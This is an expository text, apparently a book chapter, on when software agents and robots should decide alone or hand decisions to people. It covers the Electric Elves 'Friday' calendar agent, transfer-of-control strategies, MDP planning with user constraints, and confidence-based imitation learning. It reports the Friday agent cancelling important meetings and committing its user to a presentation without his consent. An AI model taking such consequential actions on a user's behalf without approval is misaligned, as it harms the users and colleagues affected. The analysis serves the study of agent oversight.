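The group then extended the system from five people to about ten and ran it day and night. In *Electric Elves*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues describe the first few weeks, when Friday was still using the trees. Friday worked well in some ways. Users found it much easier to delay a meeting through its dialogue box than to write to everyone. Friday also correctly delayed meetings when its user was stuck on the drive to work and couldn't respond, which an agent that always waited for an answer could not have done.

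Friday's questions also changed how people behaved. Users had found it easy to dismiss an ordinary calendar reminder and still turn up late. When Friday's dialogue box appeared, they usually told it to report that they were attending. Friday then told the other attendees, so the users felt compelled to arrive on time.

This was good for the meetings, but it complicates the learning. Suppose a user answers "attending" ten times and arrives on time each time, partly because Friday asked. The agent learns that this user attends on time and stops asking, which removes one reason the user was punctual. Pynadath and colleagues don't report that this happened, but it could happen with any agent whose questions influence the answers.

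Friday's location tracking also made some users feel they had less privacy. The system posted their whereabouts on a web page that only the research group knew how to find. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) discussed privacy and office social norms, as well as adjustable autonomy, when they looked back in *Electric Elves* on what had gone wrong.

The most immediate problem was that users often didn't answer. If the second tree called for a handover, Friday asked the user and then waited indefinitely. Meanwhile, the other attendees waited in the meeting room and heard nothing from the missing person's Friday. The researchers therefore had Friday make the decision itself if the user did not respond within five minutes.

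### Four failures

Performance improved with the time limit, according to Scerri and colleagues, but the round-the-clock system then produced some dramatic failures. They give four examples:

| What Friday did | Their explanation |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Milind Tambe's meeting with the division director | It had generalized too far from its training examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, acting for David Pynadath | The time limit forced it to make a choice, and it chose wrongly |
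| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly but ignored the nuisance to the other participants |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | It had generalized from a few examples, and then the time limit expired |

Nobody reports how many decisions the agents made with the trees, so these failures don't give an error rate. Pynadath and colleagues, writing while the trees were still in use, mention only "one or two instances" of a wrongly cancelled meeting. The agents may have been right nearly all the time, but most people would not keep an assistant that handled a hundred routine meetings correctly and then cancelled one with their boss. The accuracy figures from the earlier tests did not show this risk.

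### Rules that were too general

The cancelled meeting with the director and the unwanted presentation both involved rules that Friday had learned from too few cases. The information it needed was probably available, since the attributes that Tambe and colleagues list include the most important person attending, judged by position in the organization.

But a tree tests an attribute only if doing so helps to separate the training examples. Suppose Tambe had cancelled four meetings with students when he was out of the building, and had ticked the box to let Friday do the same in future. No senior person attended any of the four, so a test for seniority would have separated nothing. The resulting rule would be "if the user is out of the building, cancel", and it would apply to the director as well. (Scerri and colleagues don't describe the actual rule or the examples behind it.)

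All four examples agree, so a confidence estimate based on them would probably have been high. The trees also lacked a maximum distance like the one in Maes and Kozierok's agents, which could have shown that the new meeting was unlike the earlier ones.

Pynadath and colleagues suspected that the problem also arose because C4.5 ignores how much harm different errors do. If a user cancelled six of ten similar meetings and delayed the other four, the tree predicts a cancellation, even if a wrong cancellation would do far more harm than a wrong delay. The second tree was supposed to catch such cases, but it had the same defect, since it counted failing to ask a necessary question as no worse than asking an unnecessary one.

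More examples would eventually have corrected many of these rules. Scerri and colleagues accept that Friday might in theory have learned to make the right trade-offs and handle all the special cases, but they estimate that this would have taken a very large amount of training data.

Their records of later use give a rough idea of how long this would have taken. From June to December 2000, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users, some with more than 250 meetings and others with fewer than 20. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled. Someone with 20 meetings would therefore have provided about ten examples of a delay or cancellation in seven months, and possibly none that involved the division director.

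### A time limit that gave back the hardest decisions

The weekly research meeting and the presentation show the flaw in the five-minute limit. Friday handed over a decision because the second tree had predicted that the user would not want Friday to decide alone. After five minutes without a reply, Friday decided alone anyway, although it had learned nothing more about the right choice.

The limit also expired far more often in some situations than in others. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialogue box on their workstation, an hour to answer a message on the Palm, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. They model the chance of an answer as constant from one minute to the next. In that case, the probability of an answer within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average response time in minutes. For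 a five-minute limit, this gives:

| Type of question | Average response time | Chance of an answer within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue box on the workstation | 5 minutes | 63% |
| Message on the Palm | 1 hour | 8% |
| Request to give a presentation | 2 days | 0.2% |

Users therefore usually had time to answer if they were at their desks, but rarely if they were elsewhere, which is when Friday was most likely to need help with a late arrival. For presentations, the limit was five minutes, so Friday would almost always decide.

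Unanswered questions can do more damage than the agent's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose Friday would be right about 95% of the decisions it keeps but only 60% of those it hands over. Of 100 decisions, it keeps 80 and gets 4 wrong. It sends the other 20 to the user's Palm, where about 18 go unanswered. Friday then makes those decisions itself and gets about 7 wrong, so most of its mistakes are in decisions it had rightly handed over.

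In the mathematical model that Scerri and colleagues later built, giving the user five minutes to answer and then acting works well if the agent's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly if the user's decision is worth ten times as much. Both situations occurred in the office, depending on how important the meeting was, but Friday followed the same procedure in each.

Their remedy for the research meeting and the presentation was to give the user more time to answer. Delaying a meeting briefly to get an answer is a nuisance, but it can be much less harmful than wrongly cancelling the meeting. Friday could delay meetings, but under the time limit it did not consider doing so to wait for an answer.

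### Costs that fell on other people

The meeting that Friday delayed almost 50 times is the strangest of the four cases, because Friday was following its rule correctly. Every five minutes the user had still not arrived, so Friday delayed the meeting by another five minutes, as the rule prescribed. Each delay was reasonable by itself, but together they came to about four hours. One long delay or a cancellation would have been much better for everyone else.

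More examples would not necessarily have fixed this. If users do choose a five-minute delay when they are slightly late, more records of that choice make the rule look more reliable. To learn to stop delaying a meeting, the tree would have needed the number of earlier delays as an attribute and examples of meetings that had been delayed many times. Scerri and colleagues conclude that the agent needed to plan ahead, so that it could replace a series of disruptive actions with a single, less disruptive one.

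The other participants also had no say in the training. Friday learned from its user's choices and permissions, so inconvenience to colleagues affected the rules only as far as that user considered it when answering. A user who is running late may well think a five-minute delay is harmless, but it adds up to 25 minutes of lost time for five people in a meeting room, and the eleventh such delay annoys them more than the first.

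The same omission explains the original problem of unanswered questions. Waiting doesn't hurt the absent user, so an agent that considers only its user's wishes has no reason to stop waiting. If it sends a question to the Palm and waits an hour for an answer, which is the average, five colleagues lose five hours between them. Horvitz's expected-utility formulas might have prevented some of the wrong cancellations, but they would not have helped here, because they assume that the user answers promptly.

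### Where the trees might have worked

The researchers replaced the trees with a planning method that accounts for these consequences, and many people used the system every day only after that change. This is fairly strong evidence that the original design was unsuitable for the office, but weaker evidence about why, because the new method changed several things at once. For example, nobody tried the trees with a penalty for wrong cancellations or with a time limit that depended on where the user was.

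Scerri and colleagues allow that tree learning may still be useful for deciding when to ask. They argue that an agent needs different procedures only if conditions such as the chance of an answer or the harm from waiting change a lot between decisions. Where these conditions are fairly constant, one procedure may always be appropriate, and C4.5 might learn it from a small amount of data.

One of Friday's four decisions came close to meeting this condition. The auctions for research talks were always for the same kind of meeting, so a delay did the same harm each time, and bids came in at a fairly consistent rate. The researchers found that a fixed procedure of three lines of code closed the bidding at nearly the same time as their full planning method. Judging whether a user would make a meeting on time was much harder to do with one procedure, because the user might be at a desk before one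 meeting and on the road before the next, and the people waiting might be two colleagues or a full lecture room.

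## What should the agent do if the person does not answer?

Friday applied the same five-minute limit to every question, however important the decision was and wherever the user was. Scerri and colleagues replaced this limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan that the agent makes before it asks. The plan sets out who decides first, how long they have, and what happens if no answer comes.

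### Writing down a strategy

A strategy consists of two kinds of action. The agent can give the decision to someone (possibly itself), or it can change the team's plans so that the decision is not needed until later. Each action has a letter:

- **A**: the agent decides.
- **H**: the human user decides. A number in brackets gives the longest time the agent will wait, in minutes.
- **D**: the agent buys time, for example by delaying the meeting.

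The agent follows the letters from left to right and stops as soon as someone has made the decision. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. Friday did this once it had a time limit; before that, it followed plain H and waited indefinitely. Under H(5)DH(10)A, the agent asks, waits five minutes, delays the meeting, gives the user another ten minutes, and then decides.

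A strategy can also start with the agent. In ADAH, the agent first tries to decide. If it is too busy with more urgent work, it delays the activity, tries again, and finally asks the user.

Most earlier methods gave a decision to either the agent (A) or a person (H) and did not change that choice. If the agent can take back control of a decision when the person does not answer, it can ask someone who is well informed but hard to reach.

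### Four ingredients and a formula

To compare strategies, the agent needs four things:

- **Decision quality**, *Q*(*t*), is the expected value of a decision that a particular person or agent makes at time *t*. It can change over time, since a user knows better at 2:55 than at noon whether they will be late at 3:00.
- **Response probability**, *P*(*t*), describes how likely a reply is at each moment after the agent asks.
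- **Wait cost**, *W*(*t*), is the loss that has built up by time *t* because nobody has decided. In the office, it came mostly from colleagues sitting in a meeting room. It never falls, and it stops growing at some deadline.
- **The price of buying time** is what each D costs, for example in disrupted schedules. In return, a fifteen-minute delay sets the clock for the wait cost back by fifteen minutes.

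A decision made at time *t* is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this over all the times at which the decision might come:

EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) (*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t*

For the strategy H(*T*)A, the calculation splits at the time limit *T*:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) (*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *S*(*T*) (*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*))

Here *Q*ₕ is the quality of the user's decision, *Q*ₐ is the quality of the agent's, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that the user has not replied by time *T*. Each D splits the calculation once more, subtracts the penalty for using D, and shifts the time used in *W*. If the user always answers at once, there is no penalty for waiting, and the calculation reduces to the simpler comparison that Horvitz used for LookOut.

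### A steady wait

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 points, and a user who has not yet replied has the same chance of replying in each minute.

If replies take five minutes on average, waiting for one costs 2.5 points, so H is worth 7.5. With a five-minute limit, the user replies in time in 63% of cases and the agent decides in the other 37%. The average wait is 3.2 minutes, which costs 1.6 points, so H(5)A is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 4 − 1.6 = 6.2. The same calculation for a user who takes an hour on average gives the second row:

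| Average reply time | Decide at once (A) | Wait for the user (H) | Five-minute limit (H(5)A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 60 minutes | 4 | −20 | 2.1 |

No time limit, including five minutes, is ever the best choice here. If *m* is the average reply time and *p* is the probability of a reply within the limit, H(*T*)A is worth 4 + *p*(6 − 0.5*m*). When *m* is less than 12 minutes, the expression in brackets is positive, so the agent should make *p* as large as possible by waiting as long as it takes. When *m* is more than 12 minutes, the expression is negative, so the agent should not ask at all.

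This happens because, after five minutes without a reply, the user will still take another *m* minutes on average to answer, and each of those minutes will still subtract 0.5 points. The points lost in the first five minutes are gone whatever the agent does next. So if it was worth asking at 3:00, it is worth continuing to wait at 3:05.

The first of three lemmas that Scerri and colleagues present gives the general condition. An agent should eventually take a decision back if there is some point at which the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. They conclude that if wait costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. (This assumes that it was right to hand it over. In the 60-minute case, an agent that has asked by mistake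 should take the decision back immediately.)

### When a time limit pays

A limit on waiting makes sense if each minute of delay does more harm as the wait goes on. Suppose replies take five minutes on average, and the agent loses 0.5 points a minute for the first ten minutes but 3 points a minute after that, because people start to miss their next appointments. After ten minutes of silence, the agent can expect to wait another five minutes and lose another 15 points. The user's decision is only 6 points better than the agent's own, so the agent should stop waiting and decide itself. H(10)A has an expected value of about 7.0 points, compared with 5.8 for waiting indefinitely and 4 for deciding at once.

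A limit also makes sense if a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 0.5 points, and the agent is 80% sure that the user is at a desk, where replies take five minutes on average. Otherwise the user is away, and replies take an hour on average. Waiting indefinitely is worth only 2 points because the long waits lose so many points, while H(10)A is worth 5.7. After ten minutes of silence, the probability that the user is at the desk has fallen from 80% to 39%, so waiting is much harder to justify than it was at the start.

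Real reply times seem to follow this second pattern. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) found that most replies between pairs of Yahoo Mail users came quickly, while the rest often took a very long time. The most common reply time was two minutes and half the replies came within 47 minutes, but the average was 1,157 minutes, or more than 19 hours. If the chance of a reply had stayed constant over time, with the same average, half the replies would have come within about 800 minutes.

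Part of this pattern comes from differences an agent could take into account before it asks. For example, Kooti and colleagues found that emails received at night or on weekends got slower replies. A calendar agent that used separate averages for day and night would learn less from silence, because it would already have expected some of the long waits. Email is also a slower medium than a dialogue box. However, these figures include only messages that received a reply. Counting the unanswered ones would make the chance of a reply fall even faster.

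Friday's designers modeled the chance of a reply as constant while the user stayed in one place. In their model, limiting how long the agent waited for a reply was worthwhile because the harm from waiting grew exponentially.

### Is it worth buying time?

The second lemma covers delays. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the expected wait cost by more than its price.

In the example where waiting loses points faster after ten minutes, suppose the agent delays the meeting by ten minutes at that point instead of deciding. It then has another ten minutes at the lower rate, so its position is again worth about 7.0 points, minus the points lost by delaying the meeting. Deciding is worth 4 points, so the agent should delay the meeting if that loses less than 3 points.

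The benefit of waiting longer depends on how quickly the user is likely to answer. If replies take an hour on average, another ten minutes will probably pass without one, and the agent will have delayed for nothing. If they take one minute, the user will almost always answer within the first ten, so the agent will rarely need more time. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where a delay was most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

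Their third lemma is that any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the harm from waiting, the reply times and the quality of the decisions. In practice, the number is limited because each delay of the same meeting annoys people more than the last.

No single strategy is therefore best everywhere. In the examples above, A, H and H(10)A were each the best of the options compared in some case, and adding a delay sometimes improved on all of them. Scerri and colleagues also calculated expected utilities for typical meetings in their office, using their own estimates of the four ingredients:

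| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. HA is the best strategy or very close to it in every row. This need not contradict the claim that the agent needs several strategies, because when Scerri and colleagues write HA without a number, they assume that the agent takes the decision back at the best possible moment, which differs from row to row. In the last row HA is worth no more than A, presumably because the best time limit is close to zero. For these meetings, choosing the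 right time limit mattered more than choosing the right sequence of letters.

The enormous negative numbers for H come from assuming exponential growth. Leaving a lecture room full of people without news is bad, but it is hard to believe it is 10¹⁶ times as bad as a good decision is good. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential function because it made the mathematics cleaner, and mention that a polynomial could also have worked. The choice matters a great deal, since H was the best strategy for a user at a desk in the worked example with steady costs.

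### How Friday chose a strategy

The calculations so far assume that the user stays where they are, but a user may leave the office during the wait, which changes the best plan. The researchers therefore had Friday choose its actions with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. It consists of the states the agent could be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An algorithm then finds the action in each state that gives the highest expected total reward.

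A small example shows how this works. Suppose the calendar agent reconsiders every five minutes. The user's decision is again worth 10 points and the agent's 4, and the user replies in any five-minute interval with a probability of 60%. Waiting costs 2 points for the first interval, 5 for the second and 10 for the third, after which the agent has to decide. The agent works backward from the end:

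1. After ten minutes of silence, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 10 = −2.4, so the agent should decide.
2. After five minutes, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 5 = 2.6, which is still less than 4, so the agent should decide.
3. At the start, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 2 = 5.6, so the agent should ask.

The resulting strategy is H(5)A. Suppose the agent can also delay the meeting, which loses 1 point and returns the agent to the start. After five minutes of silence, delaying is worth 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, so the agent should delay instead of deciding. But if every delay loses 1 point, the agent will keep delaying for as long as the user is silent, repeating the failure in which Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times. If the second delay loses 2 points, it is worth only 3.6, so the agent delays once and then decides.

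Friday's reward function prevented endless delays by giving the third delay of a meeting a very large penalty and the fourth an infinite one. The penalty for a delay also depended on its length, the number of people attending and how soon the meeting was due to start.

The full process had about 2,800 states for each meeting, mainly because it divided time into very small steps. Each state recorded who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, the time relative to the meeting, and any change to the original schedule. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. Waiting could be the best action well before a meeting, because the user's plans would become clearer over time.

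Apart from the price of delays, the rewards covered:

- the value of a reply from the user;
- the cost of making colleagues wait, which depended on how late the user was likely to be;
- the value of the meeting taking place, and the extra value of the user being there;
- the cost of contacting the user, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a dialogue box.

The result was a policy, a table with the best action for every state. For one kind of meeting, Friday's policy was to ask the user first. If the user did not reply, Friday could wait and then delay the meeting by fifteen minutes, depending on how the situation had developed. This sequence is written HD. Friday looked up the action for each state as it reached it, so it did not commit to the sequence in advance.

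### Rules that users can impose

Users sometimes knew things that the rewards did not capture, and few could have expressed this knowledge as probabilities and utilities. The researchers gave them a tool for setting constraints that forbade or required a state or an action.

Some users forbade their agents from moving meetings to noon, because that was lunchtime. A user could also forbid Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user would attend. A user who always answered questions in the office could require Friday to ask there.

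Constraints also affect earlier decisions. If a meeting at noon is forbidden, so is any action that might lead to one. The planning algorithm applies the constraints before it compares rewards, so no expected benefit can justify breaking one. Scerri and colleagues prove that if the algorithm marks the starting state as safe, the resulting policy breaks a forbidding constraint with probability zero. If a user's constraints conflict, those that forbid something take priority over those that require something, and the agent can tell the user about the conflict.

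This is a stronger safeguard than a high do-it threshold, which a confident agent can always cross. But the proof is about the agent's model of the office, so if Friday's location data are wrong, the agent may not recognize that it is in a forbidden state. A constraint can also bring back the problem the strategies were meant to solve. If a user forbids everything except asking and then doesn't reply, colleagues may again wait with no news.

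The researchers tested all ten of their users' constraints together. These removed 1,180 of 2,760 states, cut the average number of actions available in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5, and reduced planning time by 28%. Constraints could supplement the rewards but not replace them, because even all ten were far from determining what the agent should do, and no single user was able or willing to supply that many.

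### Seven months in the office

Friday used this method for seven months while monitoring nearly 700 meetings. The agents usually made half or more of the delays without the user, though people still did a substantial share of the work. (This counts repeated delays of one meeting only once.)

The agents also decided five of seven auctions for research talks. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. In one auction, the agent chose a speaker whose Friday had bid that the speaker was willing but not able to give the talk. Scerri and colleagues present this as a sign of flexibility.

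Members of the group sent very few emails about delayed meetings during this period because their agents passed on the news. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting. The group ordered so many lunches through their agents that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers.

The strongest evidence for the method is that none of the four earlier failures happened again. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling an important meeting. It preferred one long delay to a series of short ones, and when a decision was risky it gave the user more time to answer. It still made mistakes, but they were typically minor, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

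This evidence is limited because the researchers tested the system on their own group, designed the rewards after seeing the failures, and don't report how many of the agents' decisions were wrong. Still, seven months without a serious mistake is a good result for agents that made many thousands of decisions about when to act, ask or wait.

### When does the agent ask most?

Scerri and colleagues then varied the weights in the reward function and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask. As they expected, Friday asked less as replies became slower or the penalty for asking grew. When replies took long enough, it stopped asking altogether. The change was fairly abrupt, because Friday's decisions were often worse than the user's by a similar amount, so the penalty for waiting outweighed the difference in many states at about the same point.

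Friday asked most often when delays were moderately disruptive, and less often when they were either slightly or extremely disruptive. If a delay causes almost no disruption, Friday can delay the meeting without asking, since little is lost if it is wrong. If a delay is extremely disruptive, Friday can be confident that it should not delay, so it announces that the user won't attend. In between, the right choice depends on whether the user is coming, and the user knows that better than Friday does.

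Friday also asked the most questions when the cost of colleagues' time was in the middle of its range, but for a different reason. When this cost was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it had little reason to ask. When it was high, waiting for a reply was too risky, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. Friday had the same information about the user in all these tests, so only the stakes changed how often it asked.

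These counts describe the policy and weight all 2,800 states equally, but a user would have reached some states every day and others never. The number of questions a user would receive could therefore follow a different curve.

The tests also measured how precisely a designer has to set the weights. Small changes around the values that Friday used made little difference to the policy. Around other values, small changes could make a large difference, especially when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. Another office might need weights in one of these sensitive ranges, where small errors in the designer's estimates would change the policy a lot.

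A separate experiment tested whether complex strategies are useful outside the office. The researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, with different reply times and decision qualities, and found the best strategy for each group. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and wait. When it grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to hand over the decision briefly and then take it back. Longer strategies were mostly useful between these two extremes.

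The 70% figure depends on how the researchers set up the experiment. Wait costs always grew exponentially, and every group included an agent that could decide instantly but less well than anyone else. According to the first lemma, accelerating wait costs are one of the conditions under which an agent should take decisions back. If wait costs had been steady and the chance of a reply constant, one transfer would have been enough far more often.

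The model also fits some results from robots. In 2001, Goodrich and three colleagues reported how well robots performed under four control schemes, from full remote control to full autonomy, as their operator neglected them for longer. Scerri and colleagues represented each scheme as a strategy and calculated curves of the same general shape, in which neglect lowered performance less for the more autonomous robots. This is only a loose check, because they already had the results when they chose how to represent the schemes.

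### Who supplies the numbers?

This approach needs a hand-built model of each kind of decision and of the people involved. For Friday, Scerri and colleagues estimated how long users took to reply in different places, how much better the users' decisions were than the agent's, how quickly colleagues became annoyed, and how much a delay disrupted them. They assumed that users' replies were right, so in the model, a user who asked for a fifteen-minute delay arrived on time for the new start.

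The decision trees had needed too many examples, and the planning method avoided this by using its designers' estimates. It could handle a meeting with the division director the first time one came up, because someone had specified in advance that wrong cancellations were very harmful. But its decisions were only as good as the designers' idea of what the users wanted. Scerri and colleagues recognize that an agent could learn this information from its users instead, but say it might need an arbitrarily large number of interactions.

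Some of the four ingredients are easier to learn than others. An agent can measure reply times automatically, since every question is followed by a reply or silence. *Coordinate* (Horvitz and Koch, 2013) describes a prototype that learns to forecast when people will be present and available, using data from several devices and information that users can add. A forecast that a user will probably be back at their desk at 3:10 would be more useful for choosing a time limit than a fixed average of five minutes or an hour.

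The harm done by waiting is much harder to learn. When colleagues wait in a meeting room for ten minutes, the agent gets no data on how much they minded, and its user isn't there to see it. The agent could ask them, but this would add interruptions. The quality of the agent's own decisions is between the two in difficulty. The agent can compare its predictions with users' replies, but the most harmful mistakes are rare, so even a long record may contain none.

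A designer who can't estimate all four could still use part of the method. If they know only that replies take five minutes at a desk and an hour elsewhere, they can tell that one time limit won't suit both. In the example with steady costs, an agent that waits for users at their desks and decides alone for the others does as well as the best strategy, while the five-minute limit does worse by 1.3 points in one case and 1.9 in the other.

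### Several agents and one person

Friday planned each decision as if it were the user's only one. Scerri and colleagues point out that this stops working well when an agent hands over many decisions together, because the user then takes longer to answer each one. The problem gets worse when many agents depend on a few people. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) extended the strategies to large teams of uncrewed aircraft with a few human operators. In their system, a mobile software agent carries the decision around the team and either gets a person's input or makes the decision itself.

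*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyzes a newer version of this situation, in which one person oversees several AI agents with separate tasks. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time its user would accept, and can ask the person or search old records. While it waits for a reply, it can work on other parts of its task or keep searching. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

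A failed search is evidence that the answer isn't in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two failures, 14%. At some point, another search is no longer worth the effort.

An agent with plenty of other work may have reason to ask sooner. If the person is available in one period out of five, an agent that asks immediately and then does six periods of other work has a 74% chance of having its answer by the time it finishes. If it asks only after finishing that work, it will wait five periods on average, counting the one in which the person answers. Friday did not have this option, because its colleagues could do little except wait for the decision.

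Wang and colleagues prove that ranking the questions by looking at each agent separately can't always give the best result, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by needing the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study with language-model agents that carried out purchasing tasks.

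Like Friday's planner, this method needs someone to supply the probabilities and costs, and it assumes the person's answers are right. It also assumes that the person is equally likely to be available in every period, however long the agents have been waiting. If real users resemble the email users that Kooti and colleagues studied, a long silence suggests the person has gone away for a while. All the waiting agents should then expect a longer wait, and some should go back to searching.

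## How do robots learn what to do and when to ask at the same time?

A robot may act several times a second, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one, whereas a calendar agent that mishandles one meeting faces much the same calendar the next morning. If a robot car steers slightly too far to the left, its next camera image shows the road from an unusual angle. The driver it learned from never drove there, so the car has no example of how to get back.

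Learning what to do is the central problem of imitation learning, in which a robot learns a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) from a teacher's demonstrations. A robot that asks for help has to learn when to ask while it is still learning what to do.

### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations its teacher visits, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* steps once it is in control. For example, if a robot has a 0.1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from its first mistake, it gets about 4.9 steps wrong on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. Over 200 steps it gets about 19 wrong, nearly four times as many.

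More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover. A policy for a Super Mario game had the same problem. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the policy often got stuck when it was right next to one.

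Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy.
2. The robot acts on this policy and records the situations it gets into.
3. The teacher gives the right action for each of these situations.
4. The robot adds the answers to all its earlier examples, relearns, and returns to the second step.

After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off the track. If the teacher's policy can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the bound on how much worse the learner does than the teacher grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

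DAgger solves the learning problem but has no rule for when the robot should hand over to a person. In its simplest form, the robot always drives after the first round, even when it crashes, and the teacher labels every situation. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people steer badly when they don't feel the effects of their steering, and that constant labeling quickly exhausts them.

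### Confidence-based autonomy

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) let the robot choose which situations the teacher handles. The robot practices the task with its current policy and stops to ask when it needs a demonstration. Like DAgger, it therefore collects examples in situations that its own actions lead to.

The policy is a classifier, which picks one of a fixed set of actions and reports a confidence in it. The robot asks for help in two kinds of situation. A situation is unfamiliar if it is far from every earlier demonstration, and ambiguous if the teacher has chosen different actions in situations that look alike to the robot. Each has its own test:

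- **Distance.** The robot finds the most similar demonstration. It asks if this is more than three times as far away as demonstrations typically are from their own nearest neighbors.
- **Confidence.** The robot asks if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

The robot needs both the confidence test and the distance test. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where they have no data. The distance test catches this case. It has the same purpose as the maximum distance in Maes and Kozierok's calendar agents, but the robot calculates the threshold from the data.

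The robot also calculates a separate confidence threshold for each boundary between actions. It trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The threshold for a boundary is the average confidence of the test cases that the classifier got wrong there. If three mistakes had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.67.

This adapts well to data in which some actions are easy to tell apart and others are not, but it isn't very strict. In the example, the robot would still have made the third mistake without asking. If the robot makes no mistakes in the test, the threshold is zero and it never asks because of low confidence, even if the test was too short to be good evidence. Chernova and Veloso mention that a designer who wants a more cautious robot could use the maximum instead of the average.

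When the robot asks, it pauses but keeps observing. If the situation changes and the robot becomes confident again, it carries on without an answer. If the teacher answers, the robot stores the answer with the latest situation, which is probably the one the teacher was responding to.

None of this catches mistakes that the robot makes confidently. When the teacher sees one, they give a corrective demonstration by entering the action that the robot should have taken. The robot stores that action with the situation in which it made the wrong choice. For example, if the car has driven too close to the one in front, the teacher can tell it that it should have changed lanes a moment earlier.

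### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso tested the method in a simulated car that traveled at 60 mph among cars moving at 20 to 40 mph. The road had three traffic lanes and two shoulders. The simulated car couldn't brake, so it could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Its inputs were its own lane and noisy measurements of the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane.

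They compared five ways of choosing demonstrations, each starting from the same 300 demonstrations. The collision rate is the share of 1,000 test steps that the car spent touching another car. Driving straight down the middle lane would have given a rate of 30%.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
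| Robot, several calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only as corrections | 547 | 0% |
| Robot with several thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

The robot with several thresholds asked for far fewer demonstrations than the robot with one fixed threshold (204 versus 708, not counting the 300 they shared). But a robot that only asked for help still had collisions, mostly when it changed lanes too close to another car and touched its bumper. By then it was confident enough to have stopped asking, so only a teacher who was watching could correct this mistake.

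In the combined method, the robot's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last 100. Uncertainty was a good guide while the robot knew little, but it was poor at identifying the errors that remained at the end.

The combined method needed 156 more demonstrations than corrections alone, but the car had 188 collisions during training instead of 278. That is fewer than two extra demonstrations for each collision avoided. For a physical robot, the combined method would be worth the extra demonstrations, and it would also reduce the teacher's need to watch all the time.

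The only teacher in the experiment was one of the researchers, so the results of the comparison with teacher-chosen demonstrations may depend as much on that person as on the method. The final collision rates of 1.9% and 2.7% represent only 19 and 27 steps, which could come from a handful of collisions. The simulator paused during each request, whereas a real car at 60 mph would travel about 130 meters during a five-second wait for an answer.

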